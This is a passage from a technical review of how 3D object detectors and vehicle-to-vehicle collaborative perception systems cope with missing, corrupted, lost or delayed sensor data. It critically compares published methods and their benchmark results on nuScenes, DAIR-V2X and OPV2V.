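MoME avoids the dependence by giving each sensor its own decoder. It starts from a fixed set of object queries, each a list of numbers that represents one possible object at a certain point in space. A decoder turns a query into a box by collecting information from the sensor features. One of MoME's three decoders uses only the camera features, another uses only the LiDAR features, and the third uses both.

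A router chooses the decoder for each query. It projects the query's point onto the LiDAR grid and onto the camera image that covers that point. It then calculates a probability for each decoder from a small window around each projected point (5 by 5 squares on the grid, 15 by 15 cells in the image features), and the decoder with the highest probability processes the query. MoME can therefore use LiDAR alone for a car hidden by mud on the camera lens and both sensors for the car next to it.

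Park and colleagues first train the three decoders on complete data, minimising the sum of their errors:

L = L_camera + L_LiDAR + L_both

The camera decoder never receives LiDAR features, so it cannot depend on them. The researchers then freeze the decoders and train only the router. They remove the LiDAR from a third of the examples and the cameras from another third. The router's loss is −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the right decoder, such as the camera-only decoder when the LiDAR is missing.

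MoME builds on CMT, which has a single decoder, and improves its mAP by 4.2 points when LiDAR is missing and 1.9 points when cameras are missing. It takes only slightly longer per frame, 274 milliseconds against 270 for CMT, because each query still passes through only one decoder.

The router is essential. When Park and colleagues instead ran all three decoders and kept the output with the highest confidence, mAP on clean data fell to 33.4, because the decoders' confidence values were not comparable. This version still has the best robustness ratio in the paper, at 113%, because the ratio divides the average score under failures by the clean score, so a low clean score raises it.

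The small windows also raised the ratio. It was 74.1% with a router that used features from the whole scene, below CMT's 78.4%, and rose to 80.5% with the windows, at almost the same clean score.

### Predicting the missing features

Li and colleagues leave the detector as it is and fill the gap in its input. Their add-on, ModalPatch, stores the features of the last six frames for each sensor. When a sensor's data is missing at time t, a small network estimates from this memory how the features have changed since the previous frame, and adds the change:

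F̂(t) = F(t−1) + ΔF(t)

No features are missing during training, so the true features F are available, and training minimises the squared difference between F and each prediction F̂. At run time, the predicted features replace the missing ones in the memory. If the gap continues, each new prediction builds on the last, and errors accumulate.

ModalPatch also estimates how far off each prediction is likely to be. For each location it outputs a variance σ² and trains it by minimising

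½ · ( ‖F̂ − F‖² / σ² + log σ² )

For a given squared error, this expression is lowest when σ² equals that squared error. Setting σ² too low, which overstates certainty, makes the first term large, and setting it too high makes the second term large. A further step uses each sensor's features to improve the other's, giving less weight to locations with high variance.

In the tests, each sensor drops out of each frame independently with a probability of 10%, 30% or 50%. At 30%, both sensors are missing in 9% of frames. The table gives mAP without and with ModalPatch.

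| Detector | Nothing missing | 10% missing | 30% missing | 50% missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniBEV | 64.2 | 59.7 → 62.7 | 48.9 → 56.6 | 35.5 → 46.3 |
| BEVFusion | 68.7 | 60.7 → 63.4 | 43.3 → 50.6 | 27.7 → 31.4 |
| CMT | 70.1 | 60.5 → 68.0 | 42.9 → 58.8 | 27.2 → 44.2 |

These gaps are short. When losses are independent and occur at a rate of 30%, a sensor drops out for an average of 1.4 consecutive frames, and at 50% the average is still only 2. This resembles a loose connector or an overloaded computer more than a broken camera. Memory also cannot show what has happened since the sensors failed. If both sensors drop out just before a pedestrian steps out from behind a van, none of the stored frames will show her in the road.

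Like SB-BEVFusion, ModalPatch requires an indication that data is missing. Images from a muddy camera would enter its memory as valid observations, and the network would use them for later predictions.

### Weighting sensors by estimated reliability

A sensor that is present but wrong requires a different approach, in which the network estimates the quality of each input and weights it accordingly. In the example of the van, suppose the network detects the spray and raises its estimate of the LiDAR error from 10 centimetres to 20 metres. The camera's weight rises from 0.25% to 99%, and the distance estimate becomes 0.99 × 40 + 0.01 × 15, or about 39.8 metres.

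MambaFusion does something similar in every square of the BEV grid. If Q_C and Q_L are the camera and LiDAR features there, it calculates

Q = ( g · Q_C/σ_C² + (1 − g) · Q_L/σ_L² ) / ( g/σ_C² + (1 − g)/σ_L² )

leaving aside a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network estimates both variances. It also sets g, a number between 0 and 1, using clues such as the density of LiDAR points, the distance from the car and how well different cameras agree. With g at one half, this is the weighting from the example.

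Li and colleagues train their variances against a measured error, but Narayanan and colleagues train theirs only through the general goal of good detection and a term that keeps both variances close to 1. Narayanan and colleagues' σ² is therefore a learned weight, and may not reflect how wrong a sensor actually is.

Sadeghian and colleagues' detector, ReliFusion, calculates a confidence value between 0 and 1 for each sensor and multiplies that sensor's contribution by it. They train the values with pairs of camera and LiDAR data, some intact and some deliberately corrupted. This weighting raises mAP from 40.3 to 44.9 when the LiDAR covers only 120 degrees. With no LiDAR, it raises mAP from 20.4 to 24.6, but combining several frames contributed more, about 12 points. MoME does better on both failures, with 50.6 and 42.5. A single value for the whole LiDAR can't separate the missing two thirds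 of the circle from the intact third.

Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026), in *SARFusion*, use information about both the whole scene and each object to decide how to process the sensor data. Their detector has the same three paths as MoME and also routes each query according to the features around it. It then condenses all the features into a summary of the driving conditions. During training, this summary is matched to short texts describing conditions such as the weather and time of day, but the network needs no text at run time. The summary raises mAP from 70.8 to 71.1, but when it is trained without the texts, mAP falls to 69.6, lower than with no summary. Zhao and colleagues ran these comparisons only on clean data, so it is unclear how much the summary helps in bad weather, which is its purpose.

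Mohan's segmentation method gives less weight to image features that it estimates to be unreliable. He reports that its panoptic quality drops by 1.2 points under sensor failures, compared with about 5 points for the comparison method.

One might expect a network that prepares for failures to be worse when everything works. The published comparisons show hardly any such cost:

| Method | Change tested | Clean mAP | Added time per frame |
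|---|---|---|---|
| SB-BEVFusion | Dropout and averaging | 66.9 → 67.4 | Not reported |
| MoME | Three decoders and a router | 70.3 → 71.2 | 4 ms |
| ModalPatch | Add-on to a finished detector | Unchanged | About 16 ms |
| ReliFusion | Confidence values | 68.3 → 70.6 | Not reported |
| SARFusion | Three paths, router and scene summary | 70.7 → 71.1 | Not reported |

SB-BEVFusion's NDS falls slightly, from 70.3 to 69.7. Nobody has published how much dropout lowers MambaFusion's accuracy on clean data. All these figures come from the methods' own developers, who had an incentive to tune their designs until they beat the baseline. The methods are also harder to train. When Zhao and colleagues trained all parts of SARFusion at once instead of in stages, its clean mAP was only 65.7.

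### Failures that training did not include

A method could learn only the failures it meets in training. MoME is a good test of this objection, because its training included only the loss of an entire sensor. CMT is the natural comparison, since it also had sensors removed in training. MoME's lead in mAP varies greatly with the failure:

| Failure absent from training | CMT | MoME | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
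| LiDAR covers only 120° | 43.9 | 50.6 | +6.7 |
| LiDAR has 4 beams instead of 32 | 54.9 | 55.0 | +0.1 |
| Half of all objects lose their LiDAR points | 66.7 | 67.0 | +0.3 |
| Mud on the cameras | 65.0 | 65.6 | +0.6 |
| Simulated fog | 66.3 | 67.9 | +1.6 |
| Simulated snow | 62.6 | 63.5 | +0.9 |

The only large gain is for LiDAR reduced to a 120-degree field of view, a failure that resembles one the router was trained on. Outside that arc, the LiDAR window around a query is empty, just as it is when the whole LiDAR is missing. The router sends 62% of queries to the camera decoder and 38% to the decoder that uses both sensors. The 38% is close to the third of the circle that LiDAR still covers.

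In fog, MoME's router sends 99% of queries to the decoder that uses both sensors, compared with 94% on clean data. The small gain in fog must therefore come from something other than routing. The router has learned to detect missing data, even in new patterns, but there's little sign that it detects corrupted data.

MambaFusion's results support the objection more directly. The model scores 46.0 mAP on the nuScenes-C test in which the LiDAR loses part of its field of view. Based on the paper's retention figures, it would score about 50.4 with no LiDAR at all. Dropout simulated total loss of the LiDAR but never partial loss, and partial loss apparently does more damage.

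The only fault in SB-BEVFusion's training was also the total loss of a sensor. Essl and colleagues tested it on five other faults from MultiCorrupt, a 2024 benchmark, at three levels of severity each: missing LiDAR beams, fog, motion blur, and sensors misaligned in space or in time. Its NDS averaged 53.2 over the fifteen tests, against 52.7 for ordinary BEVFusion. That gain of half a point is much smaller than its 16-point gain with LiDAR alone.

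The paper reports that SB-BEVFusion retains 76.8% of its clean score on MultiCorrupt and ranks it first on that measure. But the scores in the paper's results table give 76.3%, which would put SB-BEVFusion behind UniBEV at 76.6%.

Zhao and colleagues tested SARFusion on simulated snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight without adapting it to them, and it scored between 64.8 and 69.7 mAP. In fog, they report a lead of 7.8 points over CMT, the next best detector in their table. They list CMT at 61.4 in fog, but Park and colleagues list it at 66.3, which would cut the lead to 2.9 points. Zhao and colleagues' table has 66.3 under sunlight, so one of the two groups may have mixed up the columns. In snow, SARFusion scored 64.8, below the 67.1 that Narayanan and colleagues report for RoboFusion, an earlier detector that Zhao and colleagues leave out. The weather may not have been entirely new to SARFusion,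 because its training included some degraded data of unspecified kinds.

Recordings of real bad conditions would be more convincing, but those in nuScenes are mainly of rain and darkness. The rain is not very difficult, since MoME scores 72.2 on rainy scenes and 71.2 overall. At night it scores 43.0, almost the same as CMT's 42.8. LiDAR needs no daylight, yet the LiDAR-only version of TransFusion also falls from about 65 to 37.5 at night, so much of the drop must have causes other than dark images.

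### Answers without images

Vision-language models, which answer questions about images in ordinary language, have much broader training than these detectors. Some researchers want to use them to interpret traffic scenes or plan a car's actions. In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) tested whether such models rely on the camera. Their benchmark, DriveBench, contains 19,200 frames and 20,498 questions about perception, prediction, planning and explaining driving behaviour. They put the questions to 12 models in 17 settings, which included clean images, various corruptions and no image.

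The models often gave plausible answers even when the images were badly degraded or absent. Xie and colleagues conclude that the models relied on general knowledge and hints in the question. If a question mentions a car ahead in the same lane, "keep a safe distance" is a sensible reply whether or not the model has an image.

The models in the study date from early 2025 or before, so the results are little evidence of how often current models do this. Testing for it is still a problem, because a model can earn full marks for a fluent answer without any input, whereas a detector that loses its input usually scores lower. A benchmark can expose this only if it includes questions whose correct answer changes with the image, such as whether the traffic light is red.

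## Shared observations when messages are lost

A message from a roadside unit may reveal a pedestrian hidden behind a van. A car that loses the message seems no worse off than one without a radio, because it still has all of its own sensor data. Researchers can test this by comparing a collaborative detector with ego-only detection, in which a network uses only the car's own data. If the collaborative detector scores lower, the car would do better to ignore its messages.

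### The argument that shared data can only help

The argument has four premises:

- A message adds to the ego vehicle's data and replaces none of it.
- A detector with extra data can do at least as well as one without, because it can ignore the extra data.
- Training produces a detector that does ignore the extra data when it is useless.
- Losing a message has the same effect as never having been sent one.

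The claim that a detector can ignore extra data has a short proof. Let x be the ego vehicle's data, s the message, y the true objects and ℓ the error. For every ego-only detector g there is a collaborative detector f that discards the message, f(x, s) = g(x). The best collaborative detector is therefore at least as good as the best ego-only one:

min_f E[ ℓ(f(x, s), y) ] ≤ min_g E[ ℓ(g(x), y) ]

E is the average over a given distribution of inputs. The proof covers only the best possible detector for that distribution, which training approximates from a limited number of examples. If all of those examples contain complete messages, the inequality also doesn't cover messages with missing parts.

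Trained detectors do not always ignore unhelpful data, even when every message arrives. *Send Less, Perceive More* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared ten fusion methods with ego-only detection on the real recordings in DAIR-V2X. At an IoU threshold of 0.7, ego-only detection scored an AP of 43.6. With no loss, delay or position error, the fusion methods SICP and When2com scored 41.7 and 39.5. With a 100-millisecond delay and small pose errors, six of the ten fusion methods scored below ego-only detection.

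At a threshold of 0.5, only When2com did worse than ego-only detection under the same delay and pose errors. The other five were probably finding more objects but placing their boxes less accurately. On OPV2V, a simulated dataset, all ten methods beat ego-only detection at both thresholds, so a benefit in simulation is weak evidence of a benefit on the road.

The receiving software determines whether a lost message has the same effect as no message. If nothing arrives, the software can run an ego-only detector. If only a tenth of the message arrives, a typical fusion network receives a grid with some real features and many zeros, which resembles neither a complete message nor a missing one.

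### How missing squares mislead a fusion network

Suppose the car and the roadside unit each produce a grid in which one number per square measures the evidence for an object. A network fuses the grids by averaging them, and the detector reports an object when the average exceeds 5. Both can clearly see a cyclist. The car's features give 6 for his square and the roadside unit's give 8, so the average is 7 and the detector reports him. If the packet containing the roadside unit's value is lost and the software fills in a zero, the average is 3, and the cyclist disappears from the object list although the car's own sensors detected him. The message has in effect replaced some of the car's own data, contrary to the argument's first premise.

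Taking the larger of the two numbers would give 8 with the packet and 6 without it, so the detector would report the cyclist both times. Zhu and colleagues' detector, SCORPION, takes a maximum like this at the end of its fusion step, which limits the damage from a lost packet.

Many networks use a weighted average and calculate the weights from the features themselves. Ren, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Interruption-Aware Cooperative Perception for V2X Communication-Aided Autonomous Driving*, describe a typical version. For each participant j, a small network compares that participant's features F_j with the ego vehicle's and gives every square a score. A softmax function turns the scores into weights M_j that add up to 1 in each square, and the fused features are

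H = Σ M_j ⊙ F_j

If the software fills a lost square with zeros, the square still gets a score and therefore some weight, which reduces the weight of the ego vehicle's features. If the two scores are equal, the evidence for the cyclist falls from 6 to 3, as in the simple average.

The fusion step can avoid this by leaving missing data out of the sum. The remaining weights then add up to 1 again, and where only the ego vehicle has data, its features pass through unchanged. Ren and colleagues do this for whole messages. Doing it for single squares would require only the reception mask.

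Missing squares also affect the layers after fusion. These layers combine each square with its neighbours, so a missing square changes the result in squares that did arrive. Yang and colleagues, who developed LR-V2X, compared features under heavy loss with features from complete messages, measuring the difference relative to the features' normal spread. They found that heavy loss moved the features well away from the values on which the fusion networks had trained.

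### Repairing features from their surroundings

One early remedy came from image processing. Li, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning for Vehicle-to-Vehicle Cooperative Perception under Lossy Communication*, adapted a technique for removing noise from photographs. Their repair network examines the damaged features S and produces a separate set of 25 weights, K^t, for each square t. It then replaces the square with a weighted sum of the 5 by 5 squares around it:

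Ŝ^t = K^t ⊛ S^t

Training minimises the absolute difference between the repaired and original features. An attention module then combines the vehicles' features, taking their uncertainty into account.

The formula limits how large a gap the network can fill. If all 25 squares are zero, every weighted sum of them is also zero. At an independent loss rate of 90%, this happens to about 7% of squares (0.9²⁵). With clustered losses, it happens in the middle of every gap at least five squares wide. Li and colleagues chose the 5 by 5 size because of memory limits.

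Zhu and colleagues criticise the paper for simulating loss as random noise and ignoring how a sender divides features into packets. The difference matters for this kind of filter because noise leaves some usable information in almost every square, while losing a packet removes everything in the squares it carried.

SCORPION instead reconstructs lost squares as if they were hidden parts of a picture. It divides the grid into patches and discards every patch that contains a lost square. An encoder processes the intact patches, and a decoder estimates the discarded ones. Both are transformers, networks in which each patch can draw on information from all the others, so the size of a gap is no longer a strict limit. During training, Zhu and colleagues hide a large share of the patches at random, for example 75%, and penalise the squared error only on the hidden ones.

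Discarding whole patches wastes some data. A patch that spans four packets is kept only if all four arrive, which happens 21% of the time at a loss rate of 32%. Even so, the researchers report an AP 13.2 points above the best earlier methods on the V2XSet dataset with a lossy network.

Filling in lost squares from the surrounding ones works best for objects that cover several squares. If a car covers six squares and two are lost, the other four show what is missing. A pedestrian may fit into one square, and if that square is lost, the surrounding squares contain only pavement.

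### Predicting lost content from earlier messages

If the roadside unit reported the pedestrian a moment ago, the car can estimate where she is now. Ren and colleagues use this idea in a system called V2X-INCOP. They assume that each link fails independently at each time step, and that a failure removes the whole message.

The system stores the fused features H of the last three time steps. A prediction network uses them to estimate what the missing messages would have contributed now:

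F_c(t) = f_predict( H(t−1), H(t−2), H(t−3) )

The fusion step then treats F_c as a message from one more participant and weights it in each square, as it does real messages.

The prediction network learns from a "teacher", a second network that receives every message. The training objective adds the mismatch between the predicted features and the teacher's fused features to the ordinary detection error. The teacher uses data only from participants that the ego vehicle has heard from in the last three steps, so the prediction network is never trained to reproduce messages from participants it has no recent data about. Training starts with message loss rates between 0 and 20% and widens the range by 20 percentage points every five passes through the data.

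Averaged over loss rates from 0 to 90%, V2X-INCOP improves on ego-only detection by up to 12.07% on DAIR-V2X and up to 14.06% on OPV2V. These averages include low loss rates, at which most messages still arrive. Ren and colleagues report that the system also remains far better than ego-only detection at high loss rates, while methods such as V2VNet and V2X-ViT do well at low rates but decline quickly as the rate rises. They also tested a simpler way of using history, which extrapolates the boxes from earlier frames with a Kalman filter, a standard tracking algorithm. V2X-INCOP did better at most loss rates.

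The history can contribute less as the loss rate rises. For a single sender, the chance that at least one of the last three messages arrived is 87.5% at a loss rate of 50%, but 27% at 90%. The stored features include earlier predictions, so older information can last longer, but so can the errors in those predictions. Ren and colleagues found little benefit from storing more than three steps. Like ModalPatch, the system cannot restore an object that appeared after the last data arrived.

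### Giving lost data its own symbol

Xu and colleagues' system, QPoint2Comm, distinguishes lost squares from empty ones by filling the lost squares with a placeholder, a list of numbers that the network learns during training.

The system also makes the messages smaller. The sender's encoder turns a LiDAR scan into 11,520 feature vectors. Sender and receiver share a codebook, a numbered list of 2,048 typical vectors, and the sender transmits only the number of the entry e_k closest to each vector z:

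k* = argmin_k ‖z − e_k‖²

Choosing one of 2,048 entries takes 11 bits. The system uses one codebook for where the LiDAR points are and another for how strongly they reflect, so a message takes 2 × 11,520 × 11 bits, plus six numbers for the pose, or about 31,700 bytes. The receiver looks up the entries, reconstructs an approximate point cloud and extracts features from it. If J is the set of squares with missing data, it then uses

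F_c[j] = f_learned for every j in J, and F_c[j] = F̃[j] for all others

where F̃ denotes the features of the reconstructed point cloud. If only part of a square's data is missing, the receiver treats the whole square as lost. During training, the researchers replace 30% of the sender's features with the placeholder at random.

The table gives AP at different loss rates. The loss-free scores come from a test with a 100-millisecond delay and small pose errors.

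| Loss rate | OPV2V, IoU 0.5 | OPV2V, IoU 0.7 | DAIR-V2X, IoU 0.5 | DAIR-V2X, IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 92.2 | 82.2 | 68.0 | 53.5 |
| 10% | 89.1 | 77.8 | 64.3 | 52.1 |
| 20% | 86.5 | 76.5 | 62.0 | 51.3 |
| 30% | 85.4 | 75.8 | 60.6 | 50.8 |
| 40% | 84.9 | 75.7 | 60.0 | 50.5 |
| Ego-only | 68.7 | 48.7 | 50.0 | 43.6 |

QPoint2Comm stays well above ego-only detection at every loss rate tested, including 40%, which is close to the 38% that Wu and colleagues measured on a real link. However, Xu and colleagues drop individual codebook numbers at random. A 1,500-byte packet in a real message would carry both numbers for about 545 places, so losing it could blank out a whole strip of the scene. The sender could reduce this problem by shuffling the numbers before packing them, to spread each loss over the grid.

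The paper also does not show how much the placeholder contributes. Without masked training, AP at IoU 0.7 falls from 82.2 to 80.5 on OPV2V and from 53.5 to 52.6 on DAIR-V2X, but this comparison was made without packet loss. The researchers did not test a version without masked training, or any competing method, with packet loss.

### Reconstruction from fragments and the ego vehicle's view

In LR-V2X, Yang and colleagues rebuild the sender's features from the part of the message that arrives and from the ego vehicle's own features.

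The sender compresses its feature grid X, 128 by 256 squares, into the 128 KB message S. The receiver gets S̃, in which zeros replace the lost squares, and processes it in four steps.

**A rough draft.** Four layers enlarge S̃ to the original 128 by 256 squares. Each layer spreads the content of a square over an area that overlaps with those of its neighbours, so squares that arrived partly fill the gaps around them. The result is a complete but blurred grid:

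P = LPD(S̃)

LPD stands for "latent prior decoder".

**Added noise.** The receiver mixes the draft with random noise ε:

P_t = √ᾱ_t · P + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The step number t runs from 1 to 1,000, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t increases. Training draws t at random, while the finished system always uses t = 700. At that step, under the standard version of the cosine schedule named in the paper, P_t is about 0.45 · P + 0.89 · ε, so it contains more noise than draft.

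**Reconstruction.** A transformer estimates the sender's original features in a single pass:

X̂ = f( P_t, t, S̃, X₀′, T )

X₀′ denotes the ego vehicle's features, shifted and rotated into the sender's coordinates, and T is the matrix that describes this change of position and heading. The transformer has twelve blocks. If z is the input to a block, the block calculates

h = SelfAttn( AdaLN(z, c) ) + z

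h′ = CrossAttn( AdaLN(h, c), [S̃ ; X₀′] ) + h

z_next = FFN( AdaLN(h′, c) ) + h′

In the first line, the patches of the draft exchange information with each other. In the second, each patch collects information from the received message and the ego vehicle's features. FFN is a small network that processes every patch separately. AdaLN rescales the numbers according to a summary of the situation, c:

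c = φ_t(t) + φ_S(pool(S̃)) + φ_X(pool(X₀′)) + φ_T(T)

Here "pool" condenses a whole grid into one list of numbers, and each φ is a small learned network.

**Fusion.** The receiver moves X̂ back into its own coordinates, fuses it with its own features and runs the detector.

Training has three stages. The researchers first train an ordinary collaborative detector. They then freeze it and train the compressor, the draft layers and the transformer to minimise the average of

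L_rec = ‖X̂ − X‖²

Finally, they train these parts together with the fusion and detection layers, keeping the network that processes the raw sensor data fixed. In this stage they minimize L_det + 0.1 · L_rec, where L_det is the detection error.

The noise lets a system trained on complete messages cope with incomplete ones. The transformer can largely copy the draft when t is small, but when t is large it has to rely more on the ego vehicle's features and on what traffic scenes usually look like. It therefore learns to work with drafts of varying quality, although noise and missing squares damage a draft in different ways. On DAIR-V2X at 90% loss, removing the noise lowers LR-V2X's mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.3 from 69.4 to 62.2, slightly below ego-only detection.

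### Results at 90% loss

The table gives the results on DAIR-V2X. Yang and colleagues call the overall score mAP, but on this dataset it is a single AP for objects at all distances.

| Method | Message size | Packet loss | IoU 0.3 | IoU 0.5 | IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ego-only | 0 | – | 62.51 | 59.33 | 49.67 |
| Early fusion | about 1 MB | 0% | 73.52 | 68.61 | 52.37 |
| Late fusion | at most 5.4 KB | 0% | 69.51 | 66.33 | 55.67 |
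| LR-V2X | 128 KB | 0% | 81.03 | 76.16 | 57.74 |
| Attn | 8 MB | 90% | 66.87 | 66.20 | 52.56 |
| F-Cooper | 8 MB | 90% | 67.89 | 65.90 | 52.87 |
| CoBEVT | 8 MB | 90% | 68.83 | 63.55 | 44.47 |
| V2X-ViT | 8 MB | 90% | 68.78 | 64.33 | 50.97 |
| HEAL | 8 MB | 90% | 64.43 | 61.68 | 50.50 |
| CodeFilling | 128 KB | 90% | 63.38 | 60.93 | 50.62 |
| GenComm | 128 KB | 90% | 48.03 | 43.16 | 23.27 |
| LR-V2X | 128 KB | 90% | 69.35 | 66.90 | 53.37 |

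LR-V2X has the highest score under loss at all three thresholds. It keeps 37% to 46% of the gain over ego-only detection that it achieves with complete messages. Its lead over the best 8 MB method is at most 0.7 points, which could be chance because the experiments used one fixed set of random seeds.

CoBEVT beats ego-only detection by about 6 points at a threshold of 0.3 and falls 5 points below it at 0.7. GenComm scores lower than ego-only detection at every threshold, and less than half as high at 0.7. The researchers reimplemented GenComm's reconstruction step in their own framework, so the published system might do better.

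LR-V2X is also slower. It processes 6.0 frames per second, or one every 166 milliseconds, compared with 115 milliseconds for ego-only detection.

Late fusion is the most important comparison for practice, but the paper does not test it under loss. With complete messages of at most 5.4 KB, it roughly matches what LR-V2X achieves at 90% loss for thresholds of 0.3 and 0.5, and beats it by 2.3 points at 0.7. A sender could transmit 24 copies of a late-fusion message within LR-V2X's 128 KB. If each copy of a box had an independent 10% chance of arriving, at least one would arrive 92% of the time (1 − 0.9²⁴). Simple repetition is therefore a serious competitor to reconstruction, although bursts of loss would reduce the 92% figure unless the sender spread the copies out in time.

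The late-fusion scores need confirmation. They exceed the ego-only scores by exactly 7.00, 7.00 and 6.00 points, which would be an unlikely coincidence for measured values. In the paper's separate scores for short, middle and long distances, the late-fusion and ego-only figures are identical.

### Equal message sizes and clustered losses

The 8 MB methods have a large advantage in this test. With 90% of the squares missing, an 8 MB message still delivers 819 KB, more than six times as much as a complete 128 KB message, while LR-V2X's 128 KB message delivers only 12.8 KB. But 8 MB messages would take far too long to send over the radio link that Wu and colleagues measured.

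Yang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with all messages limited to 128 KB:

| Method at 90% loss | IoU 0.5, 8 MB | IoU 0.5, 128 KB | IoU 0.7, 8 MB | IoU 0.7, 128 KB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn | 66.20 | 60.25 | 52.56 | 48.65 |
| F-Cooper | 65.90 | 61.67 | 52.87 | 48.67 |
| CoBEVT | 63.55 | 62.85 | 44.47 | 52.99 |
| V2X-ViT | 64.33 | 60.53 | 50.97 | 49.21 |
| HEAL | 61.68 | 58.08 | 50.50 | 47.25 |
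| LR-V2X | – | 66.90 | – | 53.37 |

With messages of a more realistic size and heavy loss, four of the five other methods fall below the ego-only score of 49.67 at a threshold of 0.7. Sharing therefore makes these four detectors worse than having no partner, at least when precise boxes matter.

CoBEVT is the exception: it gains 8.5 points at this threshold when its message is compressed to a sixty-fourth of the size, and ends up 0.4 points behind LR-V2X. The paper does not explain why. Compression may have removed features that CoBEVT handled badly when they arrived in fragments, or one of the two figures may be wrong.

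None of the methods in these tests leaves missing squares out of the fusion step. At 90% loss, a detector that did would rely on the ego vehicle's features almost everywhere, so it should score close to ego-only detection or a little above it. Comparing LR-V2X with this detector would show how much of LR-V2X's lead comes from reconstruction and how much from the other methods' poor handling of zeros.

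The test with clustered losses, again at a rate of about 90%, gave these results:

| Method | Message size | IoU 0.3 | IoU 0.5 | IoU 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-Cooper | 8 MB | 69.88 | 65.08 | 52.12 |
| CodeFilling | 128 KB | 65.36 | 62.62 | 51.48 |
| LR-V2X | 128 KB | 67.83 | 64.21 | 51.93 |

All three still beat ego-only detection, but F-Cooper now comes first. LR-V2X scores 1.4 to 2.7 points lower than with independent losses, while CodeFilling, which has no special method for filling gaps, scores 0.9 to 2.0 points higher. LR-V2X's lead over CodeFilling at a threshold of 0.7 shrinks from 2.8 points to 0.5. Much of the benefit of reconstruction thus depends on surviving squares near every gap, and real losses are more likely to leave large gaps.

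### Which objects benefit

Reconstruction may not restore objects that the ego vehicle can't detect itself, such as the pedestrian behind the van. Yang and colleagues removed the transformer's inputs one at a time, using complete messages and a threshold of 0.3. LR-V2X scored 67.3 with only the draft. Adding the ego vehicle's features raised the score to 78.9, but adding the received message directly had almost no effect because the draft already contained most of its content.

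The researchers explain that the two fields of view often overlap, so the ego vehicle's features help to identify objects in the overlap. But the ego vehicle needs the message most where the fields of view do not overlap. Its features are blank behind the van, and if the pedestrian's square is also lost, the transformer can only estimate its contents from the surroundings. The paper does not report separate scores for objects hidden from the ego vehicle.

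At a threshold of 0.7, LR-V2X's advantage over ego-only detection under 90% loss appears only in the overall score, which is 3.7 points higher. LR-V2X does slightly worse at short distances (69.98 against 70.12) and long ones (36.96 against 37.94), and clearly worse in between (57.93 against 62.20). This can happen because the overall AP ranks all detections together, so it also depends on how confidence values compare between near and distant objects.

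Results on V2X-Real, another set of real recordings, are broken down by object class. At 90% loss and a threshold of 0.5, LR-V2X scores 38.6 mAP, compared with 33.6 for ego-only detection. Three of the other seven methods score below ego-only detection. LR-V2X's gain comes entirely from the vehicle class. Its AP for trucks is 40.0, well below the ego-only 52.8, and reaches only 43.6 even with complete messages.

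LR-V2X's AP for pedestrians under the same loss is 12.2. The paper lists ego-only AP as 30.9 for pedestrians and 17.2 for vehicles, but these two values are probably swapped, because every method that shares features detects vehicles far better than pedestrians. Both values are higher than 12.2, so under heavy loss a car using LR-V2X would detect pedestrians less well than a car that ignored the messages.

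## Shared observations that arrive late or misaligned

A message can reach the ego vehicle intact and still give the wrong position for an object. A roadside unit's report of a moving car's position starts out accurate but becomes less so as the age of information rises, because the car keeps moving.

### How delay becomes displacement

Suppose the report gives the exact box of a car 4.5 metres long that is driving straight ahead at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). In 100 milliseconds the car moves 1.5 metres. When a box of length L moves lengthwise by a distance d, the old and new boxes share a length of L − d and together cover a length of L + d, so

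IoU = (L − d) / (L + d)

After 100 milliseconds the IoU is 3/6, or 0.50. After 200 milliseconds the car has moved 3 metres, and the IoU is 1.5/7.5, or 0.20. A threshold of 0.7 allows a shift of only 0.8 metres, which the car covers in 53 milliseconds. A parked car does not move, so a report about it can be seconds old and still be right.

With clock and pose errors included, the total displacement is roughly

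d ≈ v · (Δ + ε) + p + φ · r

where v is the object's velocity, Δ the age of the data, ε the clock error, p the error in the sender's position, φ the error in its heading (in radians) and r the object's distance from the sender. The terms have directions, so they can add up or partly cancel. The fusion network receives only the result, which is one car in two places. From a single car it cannot work out which term is to blame. Several cars reveal more, because delay and clock errors displace only moving objects, while a pose error displaces parked ones as well.

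When shared observations arrive late or misaligned, the network may report one car as two, or place a single box between the two positions. In late fusion, the receiver normally deletes any box that overlaps strongly with a more confident one. Two boxes 3 metres apart overlap too little for this, so both remain and one is a false alarm. *V2X-ViT* (Xu, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) measured the effect on simulated data with a delay of 100 milliseconds and typical pose errors of 0.2 metres and 0.2 degrees. At an IoU threshold of 0.7, AP fell from 62.0 to 30.7 for late fusion and from 71.0 to 38.4 for early fusion, both below the 40.2 of ego-only detection. Sending an object list several times helps against packet loss but not against delay.

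### Telling the network the delay

Research on late or misaligned shared observations took shape in 2022 and 2023, and newer systems still build on the ideas from those years. V2X-ViT gives its network the age of the data as an extra input.

It begins with the part of the displacement that the ego vehicle can calculate. The ego vehicle has moved since the sender made its measurement, but it knows how far, so it shifts and rotates the whole received grid to match. This puts parked cars in the right place. For moving ones, V2X-ViT converts the delay Δt into a list of C numbers:

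p_c(Δt) = sin(Δt / 10000^(2c/C)) for even c, and the cosine of the same expression for odd c

A learned layer f transforms the list, and the network adds the result to the sender's features H in every square:

H ← H + f(p(Δt))

The encoding gives every square the same numbers, so it contains no information about how fast each car is moving. An ordinary LiDAR sweep measures positions but not speeds, and V2X-ViT uses only one frame from each sender, so at best it can learn a typical correction, such as moving cars forward along their heading by an average distance. The measured benefit is correspondingly small. The encoding raised AP from 63.9 to 65.0 at a 100-millisecond delay and from 45.8 to 47.8 at 400 milliseconds.

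### Predicting present features from past ones

Several past frames contain information about speed. SyncNet, which Lei, Ren and colleagues (2022) describe in *Latency-Aware Collaborative Perception*, stores the sender's last three frames and processes them with a recurrent network, which updates an internal memory with each frame. After the last real frame, it continues with its own predictions, one step at a time, until it reaches the present. It jointly predicts the features and the weight that the fusion step should give them in each square, so training can lower the weight where the predicted features are likely to be wrong.

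The prediction adds errors of its own, and Lei and colleagues found that at short delays these did more harm than the delay. SyncNet therefore mixes the predicted features F̃(t) with the latest ones received, which are τ old:

F̂(t) = M ⊙ F̃(t) + (1 − M) ⊙ F(t − τ)

A small network sets M, between 0 and 1, for each square according to the delay and both sets of features.

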